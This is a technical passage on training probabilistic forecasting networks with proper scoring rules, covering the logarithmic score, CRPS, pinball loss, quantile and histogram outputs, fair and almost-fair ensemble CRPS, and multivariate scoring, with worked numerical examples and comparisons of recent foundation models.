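One argument for the logarithmic score is locality, Bernardo's principle that only the density at the observed value should count. Essentially no other smooth proper score is local, as a short proof shows. If f is the predicted density, g is the true density and the loss is s(f(y)) for a smooth function s, the expected loss is the integral of g(y) s(f(y)). At its minimum, moving a little probability from one value to another can't reduce the loss, so g(y) s′(f(y)) must be the same for every y. A proper score has its minimum at f = g, so g s′(g) must be constant whatever the true density is. This requires s(g) = −c log g plus a constant. Waghmare and Ziegel reach the same result from a general characterisation of proper scores.

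The proof doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, where the probability of one answer determines the probability of the other, so every score is local. Different scores can still train different models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used five proper scores to train language models to forecast yes-or-no events. The model trained on the Brier score, which is the CRPS at a single threshold, had the best Brier score and was best at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The model trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. The models differed less in overall accuracy than in calibration and in the kinds of error they made.

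Local losses also have a practical advantage, because a loss that depends on the whole distribution can be impossible to compute when there are too many possible outcomes. This is one reason language models almost always train on the logarithmic score, which is local. But Buchweitz and colleagues note that scores derived from actual decisions are often not local.

Efficiency is a stronger argument for the logarithmic score, but only if the family is right or nearly right. In the mixture example, the NLL's precision would only help us estimate more accurately a standard deviation of 1.48, which makes the 90% interval too wide.

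The NLL is infinite when the forecast gave the outcome zero density, but the CRPS can stay finite. For a forecast that is uniform between 0 and 10, an outcome of 9.9 gives an NLL of 2.30 and a CRPS of 3.23, while an outcome of 10.1 gives an infinite NLL and a CRPS of 3.43. One such outcome makes the average NLL infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that forecasters would have to assign tiny, arbitrary probabilities just to avoid an infinite loss. Riccardo Benedetti argued in 2010 that the penalty makes forecasters think carefully about every possible event, however unlikely.

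Which view is more convincing depends on what the missed outcome means. If the forecast is of the water level behind a dam of height 10, ruling out a level of 10.1 that then occurs is a serious failure, and the CRPS measures it poorly because it barely changes. An infinite loss is unreasonable, however, if 10.1 is a reading from an instrument that is accurate only to the nearest unit.

A normal forecast has positive density everywhere, so its NLL is always finite, but outliers can still dominate the average. Moving an outcome from the centre of the forecast to ten standard deviations away adds 50 to the NLL. For a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, moving it ten scale units away adds only 8.1. Much of the objection to the NLL is therefore about using it with a normal distribution, and a modeller can often address it by choosing a distribution with heavier tails and keeping maximum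 likelihood.

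## Networks that output quantiles or histograms

A heavier-tailed distribution only helps if the modeller knows which one to choose, and the right shape may change from case to case. A modeller can avoid this choice by having the network output either quantiles at a set of levels, such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on, or a probability for each of a set of bins that divide the range of possible outcomes. Modellers usually train quantile outputs with the pinball loss, which approximates the CRPS, and binned outputs with the NLL, although they can also train binned outputs with the CRPS.

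### From pinball loss to CRPS

The last layer of a quantile network has one output per quantile level τ, and the training loss is the pinball loss averaged over the levels. The gradient of each level's pinball loss with respect to its output is −τ if the outcome lies above the predicted quantile and 1 − τ if it lies below. These gradients average to zero at the correct quantile whatever the shape of the distribution, so the network can represent skewed or two-peaked distributions.

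The CRPS is twice the integral of the pinball loss over all levels, so twice the average over K evenly spaced levels approximates it:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}\approx\frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\rho_{\tau_k}(y-q_k)$$

For example, a normal forecast with mean 20 and standard deviation 2 has an exact CRPS of 1.99 when the outcome is 23. Its nine quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 give these losses:

| Level | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
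|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | 17.44 | 18.32 | 18.95 | 19.49 | 20.00 | 20.51 | 21.05 | 21.68 | 22.56 |
| Pinball loss | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.05 | 0.39 |

The losses sum to 9.92, so their average is 1.10 and twice the average is 2.20. This is 11% too high because the grid leaves out the levels near 0 and 1, where the pinball loss falls to zero. Dividing the sum by 10 instead of 9 accounts for these levels and gives 1.98. With only three levels (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), twice the average is 2.55, and with 99 levels it is 2.01.

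The factor of two scales every gradient equally, so it doesn't affect which forecast is best, but it matters when comparing published results. Here, an average pinball loss of 1.10 and a CRPS of 1.99 describe the same forecast, although the first looks much better.

### What a few levels leave out

*Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) describes the nine-level quantile loss of the forecasting model Moirai-2.0 as a discrete approximation to the CRPS, with a minimum at the true distribution. The true distribution does minimize this loss, but so does every other distribution with the same nine quantiles, so the loss is proper but not strictly proper.

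Interpolation usually works well enough between two levels, but it can't be used beyond the outermost ones. An outcome above the 0.9 quantile gives the same gradient whether it is 23 or 2,300, so the network learns how often outcomes exceed that quantile but not by how much. In the example, the 0.99 quantile is 24.65, but a distribution with the same nine quantiles and a 0.99 quantile of 40 would have the same loss.

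Adding more levels only partly solves this, because even the exact CRPS gives the tails little weight. For a correct normal forecast, the levels below 0.1 and above 0.9 make up a fifth of all levels but contribute only 7% of the expected CRPS.

The missing tails can also bias the predicted mean. Modellers typically get a single prediction from a quantile network by averaging its quantiles, as *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression* (2026) describes. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average of the nine quantiles is 0.88. With 999 levels, it is 0.997.

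### Crossing quantiles

Because each quantile is a separate output, the network can predict 12 for the 0.5 quantile and 11 for the 0.6 quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. The easiest fix is to sort the predictions.

Sorting the predicted quantiles never increases their total pinball loss. For a prediction q at level τ and an outcome y, the loss is τ(y − q), plus q − y if q exceeds y. If a network predicts 12 at level 0.5 and 11 at level 0.6, swapping the two predictions leaves the total of the second term unchanged, because that term doesn't depend on the level. The swap reduces the total of the first term by (0.6 − 0.5) × (12 − 11) = 0.1, whatever the outcome. Training therefore already works against crossing, and the crossings that remain come from an imperfect fit.

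In *TabICLv2*, Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) trained a tabular foundation model to predict 999 quantiles, at levels from 0.001 to 0.999. They found that the predicted quantiles rarely cross. They sort the quantiles by default, but warn that sorting can distort the shape of the distribution by moving values to different levels. The time-series model in *Toto 2.0* (2026) also sorts its quantiles when it makes a forecast.

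Qu and colleagues offer isotonic regression as an alternative to sorting. It finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the predictions in squared error, so it would replace both 12 and 11 with 11.5. The forecast then has a 10% probability of exactly 11.5. The CRPS can still be computed, but the density at that point is infinite. Isotonic regression is also harder to run in parallel on a GPU than sorting.

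A modeller can instead design the network so that its quantiles cannot cross. The network outputs the lowest quantile and then the gaps between neighbouring quantiles, using softplus to make every gap positive. If the lowest quantile is 10 and the raw outputs for the next three gaps are −2, 0 and 3, the gaps are 0.13, 0.69 and 3.05, and the quantiles are 10, 10.13, 10.82 and 13.87. However, an error in one gap shifts every quantile above it. Starting from the median, then adding gaps above it and subtracting gaps below it, reduces the maximum number of gaps that any quantile depends on.

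### Splines with an exact CRPS

A network can also output a monotone spline, which defines a quantile for every level. *Probabilistic Forecasting with Spline Quantile Function RNNs* (Gasthaus, Benidis and colleagues, 2019) uses a recurrent network to output a piecewise linear quantile function. The network outputs the slope of each piece and the levels at which the slope changes, called knots. The design keeps the slopes from being negative, so the function never decreases. Because the knots are outputs too, the network can place more of them where the distribution has a complicated shape.

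The CRPS of such a forecast has an exact formula. The training program finds the level at which the spline passes through the outcome. Below that level, the pinball loss is the level multiplied by a linear function, so its integral is a simple polynomial. Above it, the loss is a linear function multiplied by one minus the level, so the integral is again a simple polynomial.

Suppose the quantile function is a linear spline that rises from 0 at level 0 to 2 at level 0.5, and then to 6 at level 1. An outcome of 4 corresponds to level 0.75. Twice the integral of the pinball loss is 0.667 from level 0 to 0.5, 0.292 from 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.042 from 0.75 to 1, so the CRPS is exactly 1. The loss doesn't approximate the integral on a grid of levels, but the forecast still depends on the spline's shape, which here gives zero probability to outcomes above 6.

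Qu and colleagues train on the 999 separate quantiles and join them into a spline afterwards. They add exponential tails beyond the outermost levels, estimating each tail's scale β from the 20 outermost quantiles on that side. In the upper tail, the value rises by 2.3β each time the probability of exceeding it falls tenfold. In a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Pareto, each tenfold fall multiplies the value by a constant, so exponential tails would be too light. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) lists the same model with generalised Pareto tails, a family that includes the exponential tail and much heavier ones.

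The density of the spline is less reliable than its quantiles. Between two knots, the density equals the difference in quantile level divided by the difference in value. With 999 levels, neighbouring quantiles can be so close together that tiny errors in them change the density by a large factor, and hence change the NLL. The same errors hardly affect the CRPS.

### Making the level an input

An implicit quantile network takes a quantile level as an extra input and outputs the quantile at that level. Dabney and colleagues introduced the design in 2018 for reinforcement learning. During training, the program draws a random level between 0 and 1 for each case and computes the pinball loss at that level. Twice the average of this loss over all possible draws equals the CRPS, so no fixed grid of levels is necessary. In the normal example, the doubled loss is 3.00 for a draw of 0.5 and 0.79 for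 a draw of 0.9, compared with the true CRPS of 1.99. Averaging the loss over several draws per case reduces this variation.

*Aurora-X* (2026) uses this output in a time-series foundation model. Most of the network's computation runs once per forecast, and a small output network then computes as many quantiles as the user requests. Users can also draw samples from the forecast by feeding in random quantile levels.

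The design doesn't prevent quantiles from crossing, and *Aurora-X* adds no constraint against it. The tails also remain a problem, because levels above 0.999 come up only about once in a thousand draws. The quantiles there depend largely on how the network extrapolates from lower levels.

### Histograms and the order of the bins

A histogram network outputs one number per bin, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the bin that contains the outcome. Dividing that probability by the bin's width gives a density, so for fixed bins cross-entropy differs from the NLL only by the logarithm of the width, which the network can't affect.

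For the CRPS, let P be the cumulative probability of the bins up to and including bin k, and let O be 1 if the outcome falls in one of those bins and 0 otherwise. If all bins have width w, and we treat both the forecast probability and the outcome as lying at bin centres, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=w\sum_{k}(P_k-O_k)^2$$

With unequal bins, the distance between neighbouring bin centres replaces w in each term. Suppose there are five bins of width 1 and the outcome falls in bin 2. Two forecasts each give bin 2 a probability of 0.2, but the first puts the remaining 0.8 in bin 3 and the second puts it in bin 5.

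| | Near miss | Far miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bin probabilities | 0, 0.2, 0.8, 0, 0 | 0, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.8 |
| Cumulative probabilities | 0, 0.2, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1 |
| Cumulative outcome | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Squared differences | 0, 0.64, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.64, 0.64, 0.64, 0 |
| CRPS | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| Cross-entropy | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Cross-entropy uses only the probability of the correct bin, so shuffling the bins would not change it. The CRPS adds 0.64 for every bin boundary between the misplaced probability and the outcome. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a benchmark of tabular models, instead spreads each bin's probability evenly across the bin. With the outcome in the middle of bin 2, this gives CRPS values of 0.58 and 1.86.

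With enough data, cross-entropy still leads to the correct histogram, even though it ignores the order of the bins. Ignoring the order is a bigger handicap when each bin contains few outcomes. With 5,000 bins, for example, a dataset of 10,000 rows has an average of two outcomes per bin. The tabular foundation model TabPFN can use cross-entropy with so many bins because of its pretraining, which according to Qu and colleagues covered about 130 million synthetic datasets for version 2.

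A network with a softmax output may learn very slowly under the CRPS if it starts out confidently wrong. The softmax multiplies each bin's gradient by the bin's probability. Cross-entropy cancels this factor, because its derivative with respect to the probability is −1/p, but the CRPS doesn't. In the near-miss example, where the correct bin has a probability of 0.2, the gradient on that bin's raw output is −0.80 under cross-entropy and −0.26 under the CRPS. If the probability were 0.001 instead, with the rest still in the next bin, the gradients would be −0.999 and −0.002. Slow learning is less of a concern when fine-tuning a model that already makes good forecasts, as Landsgesell and colleagues did with TabPFN.

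### Open-ended outer bins

If a histogram's bins cover a fixed range, an outcome outside that range has zero density and an infinite NLL. Making the outermost bins open-ended avoids this, but a bin of infinite width has no centre and cannot have a uniform density, so the modeller must choose a shape for it. TabPFN versions 2 and 3 use half of a normal distribution on each side, according to *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*.

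Cross-entropy on the bin probabilities trains the network to predict how often outcomes fall in the outer bin, but not where in the bin they fall. The CRPS is only slightly more informative. If the top bin has a probability of 10% and a half-normal shape, increasing the scale of the half-normal from 1 to 5 raises the CRPS by only 0.02 for an outcome below that bin.

Evaluations can also leave out the outer bins. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (2026) evaluates TabPFN-2.5's density on a grid that ends 5% beyond the range of the training data, then rescales the density to a total probability of 1. This leaves out most of the probability that the model assigns beyond that range.

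### What current foundation models output

Many recent time-series models use quantiles. The first version of Toto output a mixture of t distributions, which became numerically unstable in larger models and diverged when predictions approached zero. *Toto 2.0* replaced the mixture with nine quantiles and describes quantile outputs as standard among leading models because of their stability and calibration. The stability makes sense, since the gradient of the loss with respect to each predicted quantile is never larger than 1.

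Moirai-2.0 also replaced a mixture with nine quantiles, and the model in *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) outputs nine as well. *Falcon-X* (2026) predicts a fixed set of quantile levels, following the earlier model Chronos-2. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026) also lists TiRex, with nine levels, and TimesFM-2.5, with an optional quantile output. Sundial, which the survey also describes, instead generates samples by transforming random noise. *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) examined nineteen models and found only six trained on quantiles, with four trained on losses similar to squared error.

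Tabular models are more divided between bins and quantiles. Qu and colleagues report that TabPFN versions 2 and 2.5 were trained on bins with cross-entropy. *TabPFN-3* (2026) still uses bins, now 5,000 of them, and computes quantiles by inverting the CDF. Qu and colleagues treated TabDPT as a point forecaster in their comparison, but *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* describes it as outputting 2,048 equal-width bins. TabICLv2 outputs quantiles, and so do EXAONE Tabular and Nori, according to *ScoringBench*.

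Neither format has a clear lead in accuracy. On 101 datasets in *ScoringBench*, EXAONE Tabular had an average CRPS rank of 8.72 and TabPFN-3 had 8.73. *TabPFN-3* reports a lower pinball loss than TabICLv2. However, that comparison used the developers' own benchmark and only quantile levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so it did not test the tails. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *TABRELIBENCH* that TabPFN-3.5, the successor to TabPFN-3, had the best average CRPS rank on 81 datasets.

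These models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so the rankings can't isolate the effect of the output format. Qu and colleagues did compare formats while developing TabICLv2, and quantiles beat both bins and squared error. But they scored the formats by the root mean squared error of the point predictions, so the comparison doesn't show which format gives better predictive distributions.

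## Networks that output samples

A network can also output random samples from its predictive distribution, which requires no quantile levels or bins. For tomorrow's noon temperature, it might output 19.2 °C on one run, 21.7 °C on the next and 20.4 °C on a third. The user can run it as often as needed and estimate the probability that the temperature will exceed 25 °C from the share of samples above that value.

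### From noise to a loss

The samples differ because the network receives random noise along with its inputs. For each training case, the program draws M independent noise vectors, usually from a standard normal distribution, and runs the network once with each, keeping the weights and other inputs fixed. Each run produces one ensemble member. The energy form of the CRPS is the members' average absolute error minus half the average absolute difference between pairs of members.

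Training adjusts the function that turns noise into samples. If ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the function 20 + 2ε gives a normal forecast with mean 20 and standard deviation 2. The function max(0, ε − 0.5) gives a forecast with a 69% probability of exactly zero, which might suit rainfall forecasts.

Maximum likelihood needs the density at the outcome, and calculating it for a network that outputs samples would require finding every noise vector that leads to the observed value. The energy form of the CRPS needs only the distances between samples and from the samples to the outcome. Many generative networks avoid the density by training against a second network that learns to distinguish samples from real data. Pacchiardi and Dueben (2021), in *Probabilistic Forecasting with Generative Networks via Scoring Rule Minimization*, point out that this often leads to mode collapse,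 where the samples cover only part of the true distribution. Minimizing a scoring rule avoids this problem and needs no second network.

The noise can enter the network at different places. Kelen, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression*, append it to the input or to a hidden layer. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, describe a weather model that receives separate noise at every point of its internal grid and uses it to adjust its normalisation layers. Espinosa, Cresswell-Clay and colleagues (2026), in *DLESyM-Ocean*, use one vector of 32 random numbers for the whole globe. They set the initial weights so that the noise has no effect at first, which they found made training faster and more stable.

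### How the gradient moves each member

The program draws the noise first and holds it fixed, so each member is a differentiable function of the weights. Backpropagation carries the loss's derivative with respect to each member back to the weights and sums the contributions from all M passes.

Each member's derivative has an error term, which pulls the member towards the outcome, and a spread term, which pushes it away from the other members. Neither term depends on distance, because the slope of an absolute value is always 1 or −1. The table shows both terms for an ensemble of 10, 12, 14 and 18 with an outcome of 13. Positive numbers mean upward movement, and the actual derivatives are a quarter of this size because there are four members.

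| Member | Pull towards the outcome | Average push from the other three | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 12 | +1 | −1/3 | +2/3 |
| 14 | −1 | +1/3 | −2/3 |
| 18 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Averaged over many cases, the outcome pulls a sample at x with force 1 − 2G(x), and the other samples push it with force 2F(x) − 1, where F is the forecast's CDF and G is the true one. The net force is 2(F(x) − G(x)). If the forecast puts too much probability below x, this force is positive and samples near x move up. The forces balance everywhere only when F equals G.

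### Why small ensembles come out too narrow

The most obvious estimate of the CRPS averages the distance between members over all M² ordered pairs:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

M of these pairs match a member with itself, so their distance is always zero. On average, the estimated spread is therefore (M − 1)/M of the true spread. With two members, the network gets half the reward for spread that it should.

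We can work out which forecast this loss favours. Written as an integral over thresholds, the expected loss has the integrand

$$F(1-G)+G(1-F)-\frac{M-1}{M}F(1-F)$$

It is lowest at F = (G − 1/(2M)) × M/(M − 1), clipped to [0, 1]. The result is the true distribution with the lowest and highest 1/(2M) of its probability cut off. With two members, the best forecast only produces samples between the true distribution's lower and upper quartiles. The table assumes that the network can output any distribution and that its members are independent.

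| Members | Part of the true distribution that remains | Standard deviation, if the truth is normal with σ = 1 | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Central 50% | 0.38 | 45% |
| 4 | Central 75% | 0.61 | 68% |
| 16 | Central 94% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 80 | Central 99% | 0.95 | 89% |

The resulting model's samples are too close together, so it is overconfident, although Kelen and colleagues call it "underconfident". Roberts (2026) describes the effect correctly in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*.

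Kelen and colleagues tested DISCO Nets, a similar noise-driven method from 2016, with different weights on the term that rewards spread. Halving the correct weight has the same effect as using the uncorrected estimate with two members. The correct weight gave a better NLL than half the weight on seven of nine datasets. On kin8nm, one of the seven, the NLL was −1.33 with the correct weight, −0.83 with half and 0.81 with no reward for spread.

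The same bias affects published scores because the uncorrected estimate penalizes small ensembles, though the effect is minor for large ones. *Sonny-ENS* (2026) reports that the choice of estimate changes the headline skill of its 51-member weather ensemble by at most 0.56 percentage points.

### The fair score and its flat directions

The fair CRPS removes the bias by averaging only over the M(M − 1) ordered pairs of different members:

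$$\frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

For members 1 and 3 and an outcome of 2, the average error is 1. Half the distance between the members is also 1, so the fair score is 0, while the uncorrected score is 0.5. With two members, the fair score is 0 whenever the outcome lies between them, so it is also 0 for members −98 and 102.

If both members lie on the same side of the outcome, the fair score is the error of the nearer one, and the other gets no gradient. Espinosa and colleagues show a similar problem in larger ensembles, where the highest member gets no gradient when it lies above the outcome, and the lowest gets none when it lies below. This is why the net force on members 10 and 18 in the earlier table is zero. Lang and colleagues also note that if all members but one equal the outcome, the last can take any value without changing the score.

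These flat directions don't make the fair score improper. Its expected value is still the exact CRPS, and a sample that is the highest in one ensemble may not be the highest in the next. But training can be slow to correct a sample that is too high. With two members, a sample at the forecast's 99.9th percentile is pulled down only when the other member is even higher, which happens once in a thousand draws.

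In practice, the problem seems manageable. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) saw occasional instabilities when they trained their weather model, FourCastNet 3, with the fair score, but only early in training. They started with the uncorrected score and 16 members, which limits the bias, and later switched to the fair score with fewer members. ECMWF lists another weather model, AIFSgaia, as trained on the plain fair score with four members.

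### The almost-fair score

Lang and colleagues remove the flat directions by mixing the two estimates:

$$\alpha\times\text{fair}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{uncorrected}$$

This is the same as multiplying the fair score's spread term by 1 − ε, where ε = (1 − α)/M. They set α = 0.95, as do Espinosa and colleagues. For members 1 and 3 and an outcome of 2, the almost-fair score is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. For members −98 and 102 it is 2.5, so bringing the members closer together now reduces the loss.

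The almost-fair score reintroduces a little of the bias. At α = 0.95, its bias with M members is the same as that of the uncorrected score with 20M members. With two members, the best forecast keeps only the central 97.5% of the true distribution. If the true distribution is normal, the forecast's standard deviation is 8% too small.

Lang and colleagues give numerical precision as a reason for the change. Training a large model usually involves numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which save time and memory. In the common half-precision format, neighboring numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.001 apart, so members close to the outcome can round to the same value as the outcome. This makes it more likely that only one member differs from the outcome.

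Precision also affects how the program should calculate the score. The error and spread terms can be large and nearly equal, and subtracting one from the other then loses most of the accurate digits. Lang and colleagues rearrange the score as a sum over pairs:

$$\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\Bigl(|x_i-y|+|x_j-y|-(1-\epsilon)|x_i-x_j|\Bigr)$$

No term in this sum can be negative, because the distance between two members never exceeds the sum of their distances from the outcome. In the example, each of the two ordered pairs contributes 1 + 1 − 0.975 × 2 = 0.05, and dividing the total of 0.1 by 4 gives 0.025 again.

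### Members that depend on each other

The fair correction is valid only if the members are independent draws, given the inputs. Separate runs with separate noise meet this condition, but a network that computes all its members together may not.

Suppose a network has three outputs with no noise, and training places them jointly. The uncorrected score is best when the outputs are at the 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 quantiles of the true distribution, which summarize it sensibly. The fair score instead favors the 0, 1/2 and 1 quantiles, so if the true distribution is normal, the outer two outputs move apart without limit during training.

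Roberts found milder forms of this problem in methods that correct the members of an existing weather ensemble. One method adjusts each member using the ensemble mean, so each corrected member depends on the others. For a nine-member ensemble that is already reliable, with equal variance in the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather, Roberts's formulas imply that increasing the members' distances from their mean by 26% gives the best fair score. Optimizing the uncorrected score would leave these distances almost unchanged. With two members, the fair score has no optimum.

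A transformer that exchanged information between members also produced ensembles that were too wide, although their fair scores appeared to improve. Roberts redesigned it to exchange information between forecast times within each member instead. The new version maintained or improved forecast reliability whether it trained on three or nine members, and whether the final ensemble had nine or 100.

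### Sorting instead of comparing pairs

An ensemble of 100 has 4,950 distinct pairs, and the number grows with the square of M. Sorting the members first avoids calculating every distance. If x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th lowest member, the fair score is

$$\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\left[\sum_{x_{(i)}<y}(i-1)\,(y-x_{(i)})+\sum_{x_{(i)}>y}(M-i)\,(x_{(i)}-y)\right]$$

For the ensemble of 10, 12, 14 and 18 with an outcome of 13, members 12 and 14 each have a weight of 1 and a distance of 1. The other two have a weight of 0, so the score is 2/12 × 2 = 1/3. In the pairwise formula, the average error is 2.5 and the average distance between members is 4.33, which gives the same score of 2.5 − 4.33/2 ≈ 1/3. The sorted formula has no negative terms, and its zero weights show which members get no gradient.

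Sorting M members takes on the order of M log M steps, or roughly 700 comparisons for 100 members. Statisticians have long known a formula that computes the uncorrected score from sorted members, and Kelen and colleagues believe they were the first to publish one for the fair score. An almost-fair score is a weighted average of these two scores, so it also needs only one sort.

Sorting doesn't speed up the calculation for ensembles of two or four members. Weather models use small ensembles but score them at many grid points, so their developers speed up the pairwise sum instead. In *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026) use a compiler that merges the steps of the calculation into a single GPU operation.

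The computation needed to compare every pair of samples can influence the design of larger ensembles. *TEMPER* (Vercellino, 2026) trained an ensemble of 80 decision trees on the uncorrected score and gave the quadratic growth in computation as one reason for also testing a smaller version. Sorting would have reduced the computation without removing any trees. The full model's 90% intervals covered only 69% of outcomes. Even if the trees were independent samples, the estimate's bias could explain a drop only to 89%.

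### Tests on tabular data

Kelen and colleagues compared four architectures. The simplest feeds noise into the last few layers and outputs one sample per run. The weighted version gives each sample a weight, so the network can sample a rare range of outcomes often but give those samples low weights. The multi-head version outputs several weighted samples per run. The layered version applies the loss separately to several groups of these heads so that their ranges overlap.

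One experiment used the Mona Lisa to test how complicated a distribution each network could learn. The input was an image row number, the outcome was a column number, and the brightness along the row determined the outcome's distribution. After 2,000 passes through the data, the layered network reproduced the picture in detail. The simple and weighted networks missed details, and a mixture density network with 100 normal components gave an overly smooth picture.

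The main test used nine tabular datasets from the UCI collection, a standard benchmark for predictive uncertainty. All the networks in the table have two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The CRPS networks use the weighted architecture and 100 samples per training case. They don't output a density, so Kelen and colleagues estimated their NLL by smoothing the samples. Lower values in the table are better.

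| Dataset | Rows | Five networks with normal outputs | Mixture network | Bayesian mixture network | One CRPS network | Five CRPS networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 506 | 2.44 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.40 | 2.32 |
| Concrete | 1,030 | 2.97 | 3.13 | 2.99 | 3.09 | 2.95 |
| Energy | 768 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Kin8nm | 8,192 | −1.34 | −1.22 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.38 |
| Naval | 11,934 | −6.49 | −6.24 | −6.72 | −6.65 | −6.51 |
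| Power | 9,568 | 2.69 | 2.65 | 2.62 | 2.66 | 2.57 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 2.66 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 0.91 | −3.48 | −5.11 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Yacht | 308 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.07 | −0.16 |

Pooling samples from five CRPS networks gave the best NLL on five of the nine datasets. On concrete, an older method that randomly switches off neurons did slightly better, with an NLL of 2.94. Pooling accounts for part of the advantage, so the fairest comparison is between one CRPS network and one mixture network. The single CRPS network did better on six datasets, though some of the differences are small compared with the error ranges. On protein, the largest dataset, the mixture networks did better.

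The wine scores take only six values, so the mixture networks could lower their NLL by placing narrow spikes of density on those values. Their very low NLL on wine therefore doesn't reflect forecast quality.

The five pooled networks also had the lowest root mean squared error, or tied for it, on seven of the eight datasets where the rounded errors differed. Kelen and colleagues suggest that this is because the CRPS explicitly includes the absolute error. The experiment can't confirm this, because the sampling networks differ from the others in architecture as well as in loss.

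The whole benchmark took 1.6 hours with the mixture network, 3.4 with one CRPS network, 11 with five and 27 with the Bayesian mixture network. The multi-head architectures did very well on the picture but worse than the single-head version on many of the datasets. Kelen and colleagues think the single-head network's tendency to learn smooth distributions helps on real data.

### How many members to train with

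A user can draw any number of samples from a trained network, so the training ensemble can be much smaller than the final one. Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, note that the fair score allows training with only two members. The high-resolution version of AIFS-CRPS uses two to limit computing resources, and the low-resolution version uses four. Espinosa and colleagues also use two. Holmberg, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Njord*, use two for an ocean model and add the almost-fair score to another loss. *IRENE* (2026), a model that predicts rainfall over Italy from radar images, uses ten members.

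Memory is the main constraint on large models. Backpropagation needs the intermediate values from every forward pass, so storage grows in proportion to M. Bonev and colleagues trained on 16 cases at a time with 16 members each, and each copy of the model needed four GPUs. This setup required 1,024 GPUs for 78 hours.

Lang and colleagues also split members across GPUs and save memory by storing only some intermediate values and recomputing the rest. Training on several forecast steps in a row takes still more computing resources, because each extra step adds another network evaluation and its backpropagation (Choi and Hong, 2026, *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*).

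Small ensembles also make the gradient noisier, even when the score is unbiased. We can calculate the variance of the fair score's gradient for a normal forecast that is already correct. The first two numeric columns compare this variance with that of the exact CRPS gradient for the same number of cases. The last two compare it with the variance for two members, holding the total number of forward passes constant so that smaller ensembles use more cases.

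| Members | Gradient on the mean, same cases | Gradient on σ, same cases | Gradient on the mean, same passes | Gradient on σ, same passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 6.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

Two members give a very noisy gradient on σ for each case. But much of the noise comes from having only one outcome per case, which extra members can't reduce. So if every member needs a full forward pass, two to four members with more cases are better than 16 members with fewer cases.

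The calculation changes if extra members take little compute. In Kelen and colleagues' networks, only the layers after the noise are rerun for each sample. They trained the weighted network on the fair score with different numbers of samples. The table gives the NLL on three datasets and the time for the whole benchmark.

| Samples per training case | Concrete | Power | Protein | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
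| 2 | 3.02 | 2.81 | 2.66 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.04 | 2.73 | 2.27 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 3.08 | 2.66 | 2.21 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 3.09 | 2.66 | 2.22 | 3.4 |

On the two larger datasets, increasing the number of samples from two to 20 clearly improved the forecasts, but increasing it to 100 made almost no further difference. On the concrete dataset, which has only 1,030 rows, two samples worked slightly better than 100. Training with 100 samples took only about 40% longer than with two, because most of the network runs once per case and the noisier gradients from two samples needed more updates to converge.

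## Predicting many quantities at once

A global weather forecast covers millions of quantities, such as the temperature at each point of a grid. The CRPS applies to one quantity, so developers usually compute it for each quantity separately and average the results. This average depends only on the marginal distributions, which are the predictive distributions of the individual quantities. It does not measure how well the joint distribution captures the way the quantities vary together.

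### Two towns, one storm

Suppose two neighbouring towns will either both get 10 mm of rain tomorrow or both stay dry, with equal probability, because a single storm would bring the rain to both. A forecast with the members "0 and 0" and "10 and 10" describes this exactly. A forecast with the members "0 and 10" and "10 and 0" is wrong every time. Yet in both forecasts each town has one member at 0 and one at 10, so each town's CRPS is 2.5 whatever happens, and the two towns' sum is 5 for both forecasts.

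The difference matters to the manager of a reservoir that collects rain from both towns. The correct forecast gives a total of 0 or 20 mm, while the wrong one always gives 10 mm. If we score the total instead of each town separately, the correct forecast has a CRPS of 5 and the wrong one has a CRPS of 10.
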